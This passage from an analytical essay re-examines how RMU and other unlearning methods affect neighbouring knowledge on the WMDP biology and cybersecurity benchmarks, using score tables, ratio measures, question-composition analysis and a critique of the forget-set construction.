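RMU had much the same effect in biology as in computing. Accuracy fell steeply on WMDP-Bio and the closely related subject of virology, but only slightly on the broader subject of college biology.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | Virology | College biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 |

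The published scores are consistent with an exam of 166 virology questions and 144 college biology questions, so sampling error is a little smaller here than in the computing subjects. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored at about the level of guessing in virology. Yi-34B's 22.3% means 37 correct answers, where guessing would give about 41, and chance could easily produce that difference. Only Mixtral-8x7B clearly kept some of its virology knowledge.

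In raw points, the models lost about as much in virology as in computer security. Their virology scores fell by 26.5, 34.9 and 15.7 points, an average of 25.7, and their computer security scores fell by 20, 38 and 22, an average of 26.7. In the broader subjects, college biology fell by an average of 3.7 points and college computer science by 1.3, but both changes are small enough to be noise. If either broader subject suffered more, it was probably biology.

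Like the computer security scores, the virology scores reflect both removals, but the biology texts probably caused most of the loss. RMU left the chemistry score unchanged in Zephyr-7B and lowered it by only 3.2 points in Yi-34B and 0.5 in Mixtral-8x7B, so it did not damage scientific knowledge in general.

### Two ways to count the damage

Comparing raw point losses in the adjacent subjects ignores how much dangerous knowledge RMU removed. Those losses were similar, but RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score by about twice as many points as the WMDP-Cyber score.

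One way to allow for this is to divide the points lost in the adjacent subject by the points removed from the target. For hacking, Zephyr-7B lost 20 points in computer security while its WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell by 15.8. For biology, it lost 26.5 points in virology while its WMDP-Bio accuracy fell by 32.5:

$$\frac{65-45}{44.0-28.2} \approx 1.27 \qquad\qquad \frac{52.4-25.9}{63.7-31.2} \approx 0.82$$

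So each point of hacking knowledge removed cost more in the adjacent subject than each point of biology did.

Another way is to ask what share of the model's above-chance accuracy in the adjacent subject disappeared. Zephyr-7B started 40 points above guessing in computer security and lost half of that. In virology it started only 27.4 points above guessing and lost nearly all of it:

$$\frac{65-45}{65-25} = 50\% \qquad\qquad \frac{52.4-25.9}{52.4-25} \approx 97\%$$

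All three models show the same reversal.

| Model | Points lost per point removed, hacking | Points lost per point removed, biology | Share lost, computer security | Share lost, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1.27 | 0.82 | 50% | 97% |
| Yi-34B | 1.84 | 0.78 | 64% | 108% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.04 | 0.38 | 40% | 63% |

Yi-34B's share exceeds 100% because its final virology score was slightly below 25%.

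Sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement. In the order of the table, the gap between the fields divided by its standard error is roughly 0.9, 3.0 and 1.9 for points lost per point removed, and 2.5, 3.3 and 1.2 for the share lost. On each measure, the gap could easily be luck for one model but probably isn't for at least one other.

### How a low starting score changes the result

The measures disagree because the exams differ in difficulty. Let $T$ be a model's above-chance accuracy on the target before unlearning, and $A$ its above-chance accuracy in the adjacent subject. If unlearning removes a share $r$ of $T$ and a share $s$ of $A$, then

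$$\frac{\text{points lost}}{\text{points removed}} = \frac{sA}{rT} = \frac{s}{r} \times \frac{A}{T}.$$

A claim about collateral damage should rest on $s/r$, which compares the share lost next to the target with the share lost on the target. The term $A/T$ depends only on the model's scores on the two exams before any attempt at removal.

| Model | Field | $A/T$ | $s/r$ | Points lost per point removed |
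|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Hacking | 2.11 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Zephyr-7B | Biology | 0.71 | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| Yi-34B | Hacking | 2.39 | 0.77 | 1.84 |
| Yi-34B | Biology | 0.64 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Hacking | 2.04 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Biology | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

The starting scores alone make the damage per point removed three to four times as high in hacking as in biology. Suppose a crude method removed half of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on every exam. It would be equally imprecise in both fields, but the damage would be 2.11 points per point removed in hacking and 0.71 in biology.

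Part of the handicap arises because WMDP-Cyber was hard for these models, so they had little accuracy to lose on it. Zephyr-7B began only 19 points above guessing on WMDP-Cyber, compared with 38.7 on WMDP-Bio. If it had begun at 63.7% on both tests and lost the same share of its above-guessing accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, that score would have fallen by about 32 points instead of 16. The 20-point loss in computer security would then have been 0.62 points for each point removed from WMDP-Cyber, which is lower than the figure for biology. Some WMDP-Cyber questions are also harmless, which further limits how much accuracy a method should remove. Given the share of harmless questions reported in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a perfectly selective method could lower Zephyr-7B's score by only about 16 points.

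The rest of the handicap comes from the adjacent subjects, because the models did well in computer security and poorly in virology. The low virology scores limit how bad the biology figure can look. Zephyr-7B had only 27.4 above-chance points to lose in virology, so even a complete loss would have come to 0.84 points per point removed from WMDP-Bio, and the actual figure was 0.82. The model lost virtually all its measurable virology knowledge and still did better on this measure than in computer security, where it kept half.

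Correcting only for the low WMDP-Cyber scores would not reverse the result in every model. If the starting scores on the two targets were equal, the hacking figure would be about 0.90 for Yi-34B and 0.56 for Mixtral-8x7B, still higher than the biology figure for each model. The order reverses for these two models only after also correcting for the difference between computer security and virology.

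GPT-4 shows the same mismatch as small open models. It scored 55.3% on WMDP-Cyber and 84.5% in computer security, but 82.2% on WMDP-Bio and 58.2% in virology. The virology score is oddly low for a model that scored 93.9% in college biology, and some of the virology questions may be unusually obscure or have faulty answer keys.

### Which measure suits the claim

The share lost is the better measure of entanglement, provided that the method removed about the same share of the target in both fields. RMU did so, removing 84%, 89% and 82% of the models' above-chance accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and 83%, 84% and 79% on WMDP-Cyber.

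The removal also seems to have been about as thorough in cybersecurity as in biology. To check whether a model still held knowledge that was missing from its replies, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to pick the right answer from the model's activations. After RMU, the probes did only slightly better than guessing in both fields.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tried a simpler check on the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. When the model got a question wrong, they told it so and made it choose among the other three options. It was then right 34.9% of the time in biology and 33.1% in hacking, where guessing would give 33.3%. Neither check suggests that RMU removed one subject much more thoroughly than the other, though further training might still recover the knowledge.

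The share lost also has weaknesses. It is noisy when a model starts close to chance, and Mixtral-8x7B began only 25 points above guessing in virology. Once a model is guessing, further damage doesn't lower its score, so the virology figures for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B may understate how badly RMU damaged their knowledge of that subject. Correcting for this would further weaken the claim that the damage is greater for hacking than for biology.

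The result also depends on whether virology and computer security are equally close to the knowledge RMU removes. If virology is closer, RMU could damage it more even if biology is no more entangled in general. When RMU removed law, Zephyr-7B lost 74% in jurisprudence, which is more than it lost in computer security but less than it lost in virology.

Points lost per point removed may still be the more useful figure for a developer deciding whether to unlearn at all. If a model either knows an answer or guesses among the four choices, the share of questions it knows is its above-chance accuracy, in percentage points, divided by 75. By this estimate, unlearning cut the share of answers Yi-34B knew from 33% to 5% on WMDP-Cyber and from 79% to 28% in computer security. In biology, the share fell from 67% to 8% on WMDP-Bio and from 43% to roughly zero in virology.

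So Yi-34B would have lost the knowledge to answer half of a computer security exam in exchange for removing the knowledge to answer just over a quarter of a hacking exam. That trade-off is worse than in biology, but mainly because the model knew so little of the material in WMDP-Cyber. It doesn't show that the hacking knowledge the model did have was harder to separate from defensive knowledge. A model with a higher starting score would have more hacking knowledge to remove, so the trade-off would improve if the shares lost stayed the same.

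The results for the three older methods that Li and colleagues tested on Zephyr-7B support the same conclusion as those for RMU when compared as shares. These figures come from the later release of the WMDP paper, so they differ slightly from the first-release scores for computing.

| Method | Share removed, WMDP-Cyber | Share lost, computer security | Share removed, WMDP-Bio | Share lost, virology |
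|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 24% | 30% | 11% | 55% |
| SCRUB | 25% | 8% | 51% | 44% |
| SSD | 47% | 33% | 35% | 53% |

Virology lost the larger share under every method, even though LLMU and SSD removed a smaller share of the target in biology than in hacking. SCRUB removed twice as large a share in biology, so some extra damage there is unsurprising, but its virology loss was nearly six times as large. Points lost per point removed were higher for hacking under SSD (1.44 against 1.07), higher for biology under LLMU (3.57 against 2.67), and nearly equal under SCRUB (0.64 for hacking against 0.61). All three methods damaged the model widely, so their results are weaker evidence about precision than RMU's, but they give little support to the claim that the damage is greater in hacking.

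### Studies that removed each subject separately

A cleaner comparison would remove biology from one copy of a model and hacking from another. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Zephyr-7B in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, and reported a separate average score for the MMLU subjects close to each removed topic. Their method teaches the model a specified safe reply and keeps the changes away from the main directions of its activations on harmless text. They also tested TRU, an earlier method that trains a model on structured replacement answers.

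Pan and Wang also ran separate removals, using NPO and gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget text less well. In some runs with each method, they added ordinary training on general factual text to protect other knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* treats biology, hacking and chemistry as separate targets for LOCUS, which first looks for the parts of a model that matter most to each subject.

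| Study and method | Model | Removed | WMDP accuracy | Neighbouring subjects | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where, What, and How to Forget*, LOCUS | Qwen3-8B | Biology | 64.8 → 37.8 | – | – |
| | | Hacking | 61.7 → 39.9 | – | – |
| Ju and colleagues, own method | Zephyr-7B | Biology | 63.6 → 27.3 | 64.9 → 63.9 | 57.7 → 56.5 |
| | | Hacking | 44.7 → 27.7 | 55.3 → 52.3 | 57.7 → 57.5 |
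| Ju and colleagues, TRU | Zephyr-7B | Biology | 63.6 → 26.2 | 64.9 → 32.7 | 57.7 → 28.0 |
| | | Hacking | 44.7 → 27.5 | 55.3 → 32.0 | 57.7 → 35.9 |
| Pan and Wang, gradient ascent with general text | Llama-3-8B | Biology | 67.3 → 26.5 | – | 57.4 → 26.8 |
| | | Hacking | 41.4 → 24.7 | – | 57.4 → 30.9 |
| Pan and Wang, NPO with general text | Llama-3-8B | Biology | 67.3 → 26.4 | – | 57.4 → 30.0 |
| | | Hacking | 41.4 → 27.3 | – | 57.4 → 30.3 |

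A dash marks a score that the study's main results fold into a wider average.

The best support for the claim comes from Ju and colleagues' own method. Subjects near biology lost 1.0 point, or 2.5% of their above-chance accuracy, while subjects near hacking lost 3.0 points, or about 10%. Points lost per point removed were also higher for hacking, at 0.18 against 0.03. This is the only result in the table where hacking is worse on both measures.

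But the difference is small. The computing scores are consistent with an average over three subjects with 100 questions each, so the drop would be nine answers out of 300, with a standard error of about four points. The biology average includes college biology and genetics, and if the computing average has a similar mix, it could hide a larger loss in computer security alone. Across all of MMLU, removing hacking knowledge lowered the score by 0.2 points and removing biology knowledge lowered it by 1.2, so removing biology did more damage overall.

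The two measures of damage disagree for TRU, as they did in 2024. For each point removed, the subjects neighbouring hacking lost 1.36 points and those neighbouring biology lost 0.86, but the shares lost were 77% for hacking and 81% for biology. TRU did so much damage in both fields that the difference of four percentage points between the shares means very little.

Ju and colleagues also ran RMU on each subject separately. MMLU accuracy fell to 22.95% in both runs, compared with 57.1% after the joint removal by Li and colleagues. In the hacking run, RMU and plain gradient ascent produced identical scores on WMDP-Cyber, on the neighbouring subjects and on MMLU as a whole, probably because both models answered every question with the same letter. Pan and Wang's version of Zephyr-7B got the same pair of scores after gradient ascent on hacking texts, 26.57% on WMDP-Cyber and 22.95% on MMLU. The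 scores of a model that always gives one letter don't reflect what it has kept, so the hacking run can't be used to measure the separate effects of RMU.

### When only the whole exam is available

Pan and Wang's results for Llama-3-8B count slightly against the claim. They ran six variants of gradient ascent and NPO on each subject, and in all six, MMLU accuracy was higher after removing hacking knowledge than after removing biology knowledge. Accuracy was between 28.0% and 32.6% for hacking and between 24.8% and 30.0% for biology. Both removals roughly halved the original model's accuracy of 57.4%.

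Much of the knowledge apparently remained in the model. Pan and Wang took the Llama model after gradient ascent with general text, told it when an answer was wrong, and barred it from repeating that answer. On the questions it had missed, it then got 66.8% right in biology and 52.7% in hacking, where guessing among the remaining options would give 33.3%. The fall in its test scores must therefore have come partly from disruption to how it answers, so its MMLU score is a poor guide to what it has forgotten.

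Another of their experiments avoids the problem of unequal starting scores by using the same exam for both fields. Before each MMLU question, they gave the public RMU versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B five multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio or WMDP-Cyber in a short conversation, with feedback after each answer. For the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, MMLU accuracy fell from 54.3% with no conversation to 25.3% after biology questions and 22.9% after hacking questions. For the RMU version of Llama, it fell from 55.2% to 22.95% after either set. The unmodified Zephyr-7B stayed at about 55% in both cases, and five sociology questions did not lower the RMU models' accuracy.

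After a few questions about hacking, the model no longer did better than chance on unrelated subjects. Biology questions had practically the same effect, so the experiment gives no reason to think hacking questions do more damage. It can't show that the damage is equal either, because both sets of scores had already fallen to chance, where any further damage wouldn't show.

Several other studies cover both fields but measure the damage by the overall MMLU score, which can't show which field was damaged. They include *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), which removes knowledge by focusing on the most informative words in a text. The MMLU score that Dang and colleagues reported for Adaptive RMU has the same limitation, as does the combined loss that Ataee and Triantafillou reported for three neighbouring subjects.

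The same limit applies to *ICCU*, which doesn't change the model's weights but refuses questions that match a set of written rules. With Qwen3-14B, it refused 96.0% of WMDP-Bio questions, 94.3% of WMDP-Cyber questions and 3.3% of MMLU questions. That 3.3% is about 460 questions, enough to include all 410 in computer security, virology and college biology.

### Whether hacking knowledge is harder to remove

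A weaker version of the claim is that hacking knowledge may be more difficult to remove than biology knowledge, and that a developer who pushes harder as a result does more damage. *Where, What, and How to Forget* gives this some support. LOCUS removed a smaller share of above-chance accuracy for hacking than for biology in all three models tested: 59% versus 68% in Qwen3-8B, 53% versus 61% in Gemma-3-4B, and 48% versus 56% in Phi-4-mini.

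*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* found the opposite with Gemma-2-2b. Removal with the original WMDP texts was difficult in both fields, but "especially for the biology domain", and methods other than RMU had the most trouble. The paper suggests that the forget and retain texts differ in many superficial ways, so a method can achieve a low training loss by responding to those differences without removing the knowledge. If so, the difficulty comes from the texts. The paper replaced them with questions and answers that another model wrote from them.

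*Where, What, and How to Forget* also measured how much the directions a model uses for each dangerous subject overlap with those it uses for ordinary tasks. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the values ran from about 0.19 to 0.32 across all three subjects and all three models. If hacking were inseparable from useful knowledge while biology was separate from it, the range should be much wider. This is only indirect evidence because the ordinary tasks were general, and defensive security could overlap with hacking far more than they do.

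The same paper shows that newer models could support a fairer test. Qwen3-8B started at 64.8% on WMDP-Bio and 61.7% on WMDP-Cyber, so the low starting score that distorts the 2024 comparison is almost gone. Researchers could remove the same share of each subject from separate copies of such a model, then score computer security and virology on their own. They would still need to allow for the two exams differing in difficulty, ideally by writing new questions that the untouched model answers equally well in both fields.

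## What the test questions measure on each side

A badly chosen WMDP-Cyber question can damage a model only indirectly, because Li and colleagues never trained RMU on the exam questions. Researchers adjust their methods until the WMDP-Cyber score is close to 25%, and if some questions depend on ordinary computing skills, a model can reach that score only by losing those skills too. Some of MMLU's computer security questions are about attacks, so part of the drop in scores on that subject may be what the researchers wanted.

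### Reading code and network traffic

WMDP-Cyber follows the stages of a cyberattack. During reconnaissance, attackers gather information about a target. During weaponisation, they look for a flaw and write an exploit for it. They then launch the exploit, and afterwards try to keep control of the machine undetected. Li and colleagues put most of the questions on weaponisation because it is often the hardest stage. An exploit for a valuable target can take years to write, but once it is packaged in a ready-made tool, attackers with much less skill can use it.

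| Category | Questions | Share of WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 | 13.6% |
| Reconnaissance | 20 | 1.0% |
| Weaponisation: reading assembly | 283 | 14.2% |
| Weaponisation: reading source functions | 300 | 15.1% |
| Weaponisation: reading network packets | 298 | 15.0% |
| Weaponisation: other | 361 | 18.2% |
| Exploitation | 272 | 13.7% |
| Post-exploitation | 182 | 9.2% |

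The assembly figure is the total of 1,987 questions minus those in the other categories. Assembly is the human-readable form of the instructions a processor runs, and a packet is a unit of data sent over a network. The three reading categories together have 881 questions, or 44% of the test.

Many of these questions have little to do with hacking itself. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives examples built from a template, in which the model must work out which inputs make a function return a particular value. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, describes a question about a C program that repeatedly scrambles some numbers and combines them into a checksum. All four options are long hexadecimal numbers, so the model must either do the arithmetic or guess. Programmers tracking down bugs and analysts taking apart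 malware do the same kind of work.

WMDP-Bio relies much more on recall than WMDP-Cyber does. Its largest listed category, with 233 questions, covers research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Dual-use virology and viral vectors have 228 questions each, and ways of widening access to pathogens have 135. The remaining 449 cover past bioweapons programmes and methods for reconstructing viruses. Li and colleagues describe the biology questions as mainly tests of knowledge, including practical knowledge for troubleshooting experiments. A model that hasn't learned such a fact usually can't work it out from the question.

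A plausible explanation for the collateral damage is that removing "hacking knowledge" also removes the ability to read code, which defenders and programmers need too. This explanation holds only if the models could answer the code-reading questions before the removal.

### What the 2024 models had to lose

They may not have been able to. The models had to pick a letter immediately, without writing out any working, and it is hard to see how a small model could trace a long calculation that way. Suppose a model guessed on all 881 reading questions and got a quarter of them right. If its overall score was $s$, its score on the other 1,106 questions must have been

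$$\frac{1987s - 0.25 \times 881}{1106}.$$

For Zephyr-7B, which scored 44.0% before unlearning, this comes to 59.1%. The results for all the models are surprisingly close to their biology scores.

| Model before unlearning | WMDP-Cyber, actual | WMDP-Cyber without reading questions, if the model guessed on those | WMDP-Bio, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
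| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4 | 55.3% | 79.4% | 82.2% |

The reading questions could therefore account for most of the gap between the two fields' starting scores, and that gap made the damage per point removed look much worse for hacking. The assumption is probably too strong for GPT-4, which must have been able to follow at least some short functions. Li and colleagues report only one score for all of WMDP-Cyber, so their results can't confirm the assumption for the other models.

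Some independent evidence supports this. Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP by using keywords to remove skill-based questions, then removing questions that closely resembled each other. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) kept only the questions from that version with short answers, which left 298 on hacking and 189 on biology. Llama-3.1-8B did no worse than chance on 203 of the hacking questions (68%) and 144 of the biology questions (76%). That gap is modest, whereas on the full tests Pan and Wang's Llama-3-8B scored 41.4% in hacking and 67.3% in biology.

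This is only rough support, because Deeb and Roger kept 785 of 3,260 questions and acknowledge that most of the questions their filters removed were not skill-based. They also found near-duplicates in WMDP-Cyber, such as two almost identical questions about one program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, so the test has somewhat fewer independent questions than its total count.

If the 2024 models were guessing on the reading questions, RMU can't have lowered their scores by removing the ability to read code. The drop must have come from the other questions, which are mostly about facts, tools and techniques. That makes shared programming skill a poor explanation for the damage in 2024, and it fits the small changes in college computer science scores.

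This explanation may fit newer models better. Qwen3-8B started at 61.7% on WMDP-Cyber. If it had been guessing on the code-reading questions, it would have needed about 91% on the other questions, which is unlikely given that it scored only 64.8% on WMDP-Bio. So it can probably read a fair amount of code, and pushing its score down to 25% would require removing that ability. LOCUS, which targets the parts of a model most important to each subject, left Qwen3-8B at 39.9%. Some of that remaining score may have come from ordinary code reading rather than surviving hacking knowledge.

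### Questions with nothing dangerous in them

Other WMDP-Cyber questions are more obviously harmless. Raters for *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* judged 20 out of 128 questions harmless, including one about the command for changing a file's permissions, one about compressing files, and one about running a job in the background. Anyone who administers a Linux computer knows these things. Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in the study, answered all three correctly.

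Because of these harmless questions, the ideal score for Gemma after unlearning is about 30%, or 37% if it knew the answer to every one of them. The lower figure is cautious because it assumes that Gemma did no better on the harmless questions than on the whole test, though those questions tend to be basic. The researchers stopped training once accuracy fell below 38%.

With a sample of 128, the standard error of the harmless share is 3.2 percentage points, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 9% to 22%. The ideal score would still be above 25% across that range. It would be between 28% and 32% on the cautious assumption, and between 32% and 41% if the model knew every harmless answer.

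The biology questions went through more screening than the hacking questions. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes software projects, reproduces WMDP's update notes. They show that in April 2024, after comments from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the developers dropped some biology questions with too little potential for misuse. The only reason given in the notes for dropping hacking questions is that some were too long to process conveniently. These long questions presumably contained code listings and packet dumps, so the original test may have depended even more on reading.

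The audit also seems to have defined "harmless" fairly narrowly. A random sample of 128 questions should include about 57 from the three reading categories, but the raters judged only 20 questions of any kind to be harmless, so they must have counted most of the reading questions as dangerous. If all 881 reading questions counted as harmless, a model that scored 58% on them should score about 40% on the whole test after a perfect removal.

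Attackers find flaws by reading assembly, and Li and colleagues deliberately placed reverse engineering in the middle band of hazard. But defenders use this skill too, so nobody can say what the right score is without first deciding whether to remove the skill. In a case like this, the overlap between attack and defence is already in the test question before anyone trains a model.

### Questions that give away the answer

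A model can also get some questions right without knowing the subject. Sondej and Yang removed hacking facts from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained it on different hacking facts, and checked which of the removed answers came back. Accuracy rose on 21 questions but not on another 7. They used a Claude model to compare the two groups, and its output suggested that the right answers in the first group were often the most detailed. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the first group and 14% of the second.

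Those percentages represent 11 questions and 1 question. If length made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear by chance about once in 11 tries. The researchers also found the pattern in the same data they used to check it. Still, some examples are convincing. One question is about an option called "max_len" in a fuzzing tool, and the right answer is that it sets the maximum length of an input. A model that had forgotten everything about fuzzing could work that out from the name.

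The evidence for biology is stronger. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, and options like "All of the above" are usually correct. Of 172 questions that Gemma-2b-it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, it still got 39 right in every order when shown only the options.

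Neither field's questions look clearly easier to guess. Across Sondej and Yang's two groups, the longest option was correct in 12 of 28 hacking questions (43%), though these 28 may not be typical of the whole test.

A model that knew no biology but always chose the longest option would score 42% on WMDP-Bio, which raises a problem for the usual interpretation of RMU's scores. After RMU, the three open models scored between 31% and 34%, so RMU seems to have removed biology knowledge and also made the models worse at spotting a likely answer. This fits the other signs that RMU disrupts how a model handles text on a subject, and is another reason not to treat 25% as the ideal score.

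### What is on the computer security exam

For small models, the mix of questions in WMDP-Cyber doesn't explain much of the damage. The computer security exam in MMLU may explain more, because it tests knowledge of both attack and defence.

*computer security*, a results file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains the exam questions along with one model's answers. A rough count of the first 70 gives this division:

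| Subject matter | Questions out of 70 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, weaknesses and tools for finding them | About 30 | How a buffer overflow lets an attacker run code; what Metasploit does; which tool sniffs wireless traffic |
| Cryptography, protocols and defences | About 36 | What a digital signature needs; how Kerberos rejects an expired ticket; where a packet-filtering firewall works |
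| The dark web | 4 | The name of a marketplace for illegal drugs |

The computer security exam and Li and colleagues' WMDP-Cyber both include questions about fuzzing and about Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for launching exploits. On topics like these, a lower computer security score partly reflects the intended removal of hacking knowledge.

If the other 30 questions are similar, about 43 of the 100 are about attacks or weaknesses. That is enough to make a large difference. Suppose RMU reduced Zephyr-7B to guessing on those 43 and left the rest alone, and that the model had been equally good at both kinds. Its score would have fallen by

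$$43 \times (0.65 - 0.25) \approx 17 \text{ points}.$$

The actual fall was 20 points. For Mixtral-8x7B, the same calculation gives 24 points, and the actual fall was 22. Both models could have lost almost all of these points on questions about attacks.

Yi-34B, by contrast, lost 38 points, and the calculation accounts for only 25. Even if it had answered all 43 attack questions correctly before unlearning and guessed on them afterwards, it would have lost only 32. Some of its loss probably came from questions on cryptography, protocols and defences, which is collateral damage. The six-point gap is not large, though, given that the count of attack questions is rough and luck affects scores on a set of 100 questions.

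The 43 also include questions for defenders. One asks how to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Another asks why a certain defence stops attackers from learning a key by timing a server's replies. Seven of the first 70 are about buffer overflows, and several of those concern what makes a program vulnerable, such as failing to check the length of an input, which programmers need to know to write secure code.

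WMDP-Cyber also includes questions that are mainly about defenders' problems. *SHRED* gives one about where to place a canary, a value in memory that reveals a buffer overflow before the attacker can exploit it. Another, in Deeb and Roger's examples, is about the best way to begin analysing malware that disguises its own code. A model that can no longer answer these questions has lost defensive knowledge, but the test counts this as successful removal.

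A lower score on the computer security exam is weaker evidence of collateral damage than it looks, and a lower WMDP-Cyber score can include some collateral damage. Sorting the questions on both exams by who would use the answer, then scoring each group separately, would help separate the intended loss from the collateral damage. This would take little work because RMU versions of Zephyr-7B are already public, so no new training is needed.

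Some questions test little that matters to attackers or defenders. Losing facts such as the length of an MD5 digest, or which Trojan steals instant-messaging passwords, hardly makes a model less useful to a security team. In the Hugging Face copy, a question on integer overflow has a wrong answer marked as correct, and the right answer is among the other options.

### From exam scores to real attacks

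Even a perfect set of questions would not show whether the scores reflect a model's usefulness in real attacks. The 122 withheld questions provide a partial check on this in biology, but Li and colleagues had no such set for hacking. The WMDP paper's evidence for its general claim that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use therefore comes only from biology. Experts' worries about sensitive information centred on biology and chemistry, so two extra specialists reviewed every question in those fields and none of the hacking questions.

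The gap between knowledge and practical ability matters more in hacking because an attack depends so much on skill. WMDP-Cyber includes some very simple exploit-writing tasks, but choosing one of four answers is very different from finding an unknown flaw, exploiting it and moving through a network unnoticed.

A low score may not be very reassuring either. Many of the exploitation and post-exploitation questions concern particular tools, such as the first step in setting up a certain feature of Empire, a program for controlling compromised machines. An attacker, or a model with web access, could often look up such details. The ability to read unfamiliar assembly is much harder to replace with a search. If the small models were guessing on the reading questions, RMU mostly removed the knowledge that is easiest to look up in a manual.

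Defensive ability is just as hard to infer from these scores. Li and colleagues used MMLU and MT-Bench, the graded test of conversation, to check what the models had kept. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* used MMLU and measured how well the unlearned models predicted written answers to harmless computing questions. Those questions are closer to the skills at risk, but neither study had the unlearned models repair a vulnerable program or investigate an intrusion.

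Exam scores could miss serious damage on tasks like those. In the second study, models unlearned with RMU often produced strings of nonsense when they wrote out their answers. A multiple-choice exam that records only the most likely letter would not detect this, but a security engineer asking for a patch would notice immediately. Exam scores could also overstate the damage, since a model that has forgotten the names of attack tools might still be good at reviewing code. Giving a model the same practical tasks, both offensive and defensive, before and after unlearning would test this directly.

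## The texts chosen to forget and to keep

RMU's formula doesn't define what counts as dangerous, so any distinction between attack and defence has to come from the training texts. Li and colleagues collected these texts in very different ways for biology and for hacking. The hacking texts separate attack from defence poorly, both in the set to forget and in the set to keep.

### Research papers and GitHub passages

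The biology forget set includes the papers that experts used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. These papers come from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For the hacking forget set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, where programmers share code and documentation, using about 20 terms. Some of these terms clearly relate to attacks, such as "firewall bypass", "evading detection" and "data exfiltration" (copying data out of a network).

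Other terms on the list also describe defenders' work. Three concern fuzzing, which developers use to find crashes in their own programs before release. Dynamic analysis means running a program to watch what it does, a standard way to study malware. Network administrators use network sniffing, or capturing traffic as it passes, to trace faults and intrusions. The list also includes JTAG, a connection engineers use to test and debug circuit boards.

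Li and colleagues then had Mixtral-8x7B, one of the models they later applied unlearning to, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail. They kept only passages rated 9 or 10. To count as offensive, a passage had to contain procedures, details or code that "would allow a user to perform offensive operations". This filter removes vague or irrelevant passages, but a good fuzzing tutorial could pass even if its author wrote it for developers.

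*SHRED* quotes some of the passages that got through. One explains how to run a router's firmware in an emulator for security research, which the paper calls a benign workflow. Another lists ways a program can detect that it is running in a virtual machine. Malware uses such checks to hide from analysts, so analysts need to know them too.

The rating prompt also instructed Mixtral to reject textbooks that discuss attacks without enough detail to carry one out. The forget set should therefore consist mostly of practical instructions, whereas MMLU's computer security exam contains many textbook questions. If the filter worked, much of the drop in scores on that exam came from RMU's effect spreading beyond the kind of text in the forget set.

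### How well the hacking texts match the questions

*SHRED* searched each forget set for words of seven or more characters from the correct answers to the matching questions. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the hacking questions. Many of the hacking matches were accidental. For a question about where to place a stack canary, the match was the word "address", which in the forget set referred to a network card's address. Only one of the five matches the researchers inspected involved related knowledge, a command for the attack tool Empire. They estimated that the forget set covers the answers to about 10–15% of WMDP-Cyber.

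That estimate is very uncertain. With one genuine match in five, the true rate among all the matches could be from under 1% to about 70%. The word search also misses answers made up of short terms or numbers, which are common in questions about reading code. If none of the 881 code-reading questions had a match, the 916 or so matches would cover 83% of the remaining questions, not far below the biology figure. That 83% is too high, because at least one question about running a program matched. Still, part of the gap between the fields probably comes from the types of question.

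The hacking texts do better in other comparisons. *From Domains to Instances* (2026), which proposes a way to generate forget sets automatically, plotted several collections of text by meaning and measured how far each lay from the centre of its field. Li and colleagues' hacking texts were closest to the centre of cybersecurity, ahead of all the generated sets. But that centre presumably includes defence as well, so being close to it doesn't show that the texts are specific to attacks.

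Still, the mismatch may help explain how RMU lowers WMDP-Cyber scores. The *SHRED* method, which lowers the probability of particular informative words in the forget texts, reduced Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points, while RMU reduced it by almost 16. The *SHRED* researchers think RMU does more because it disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole field, including questions outside the forget set. Disruption that broad would also affect answers to questions about defence.

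The biology results are a problem for this explanation. The forget texts there were the source papers, which should have made RMU more selective, but the virology scores of Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B still fell to the level of guessing. Well-matched forget texts were not enough to protect the neighbouring subject.

### Trying other texts to forget

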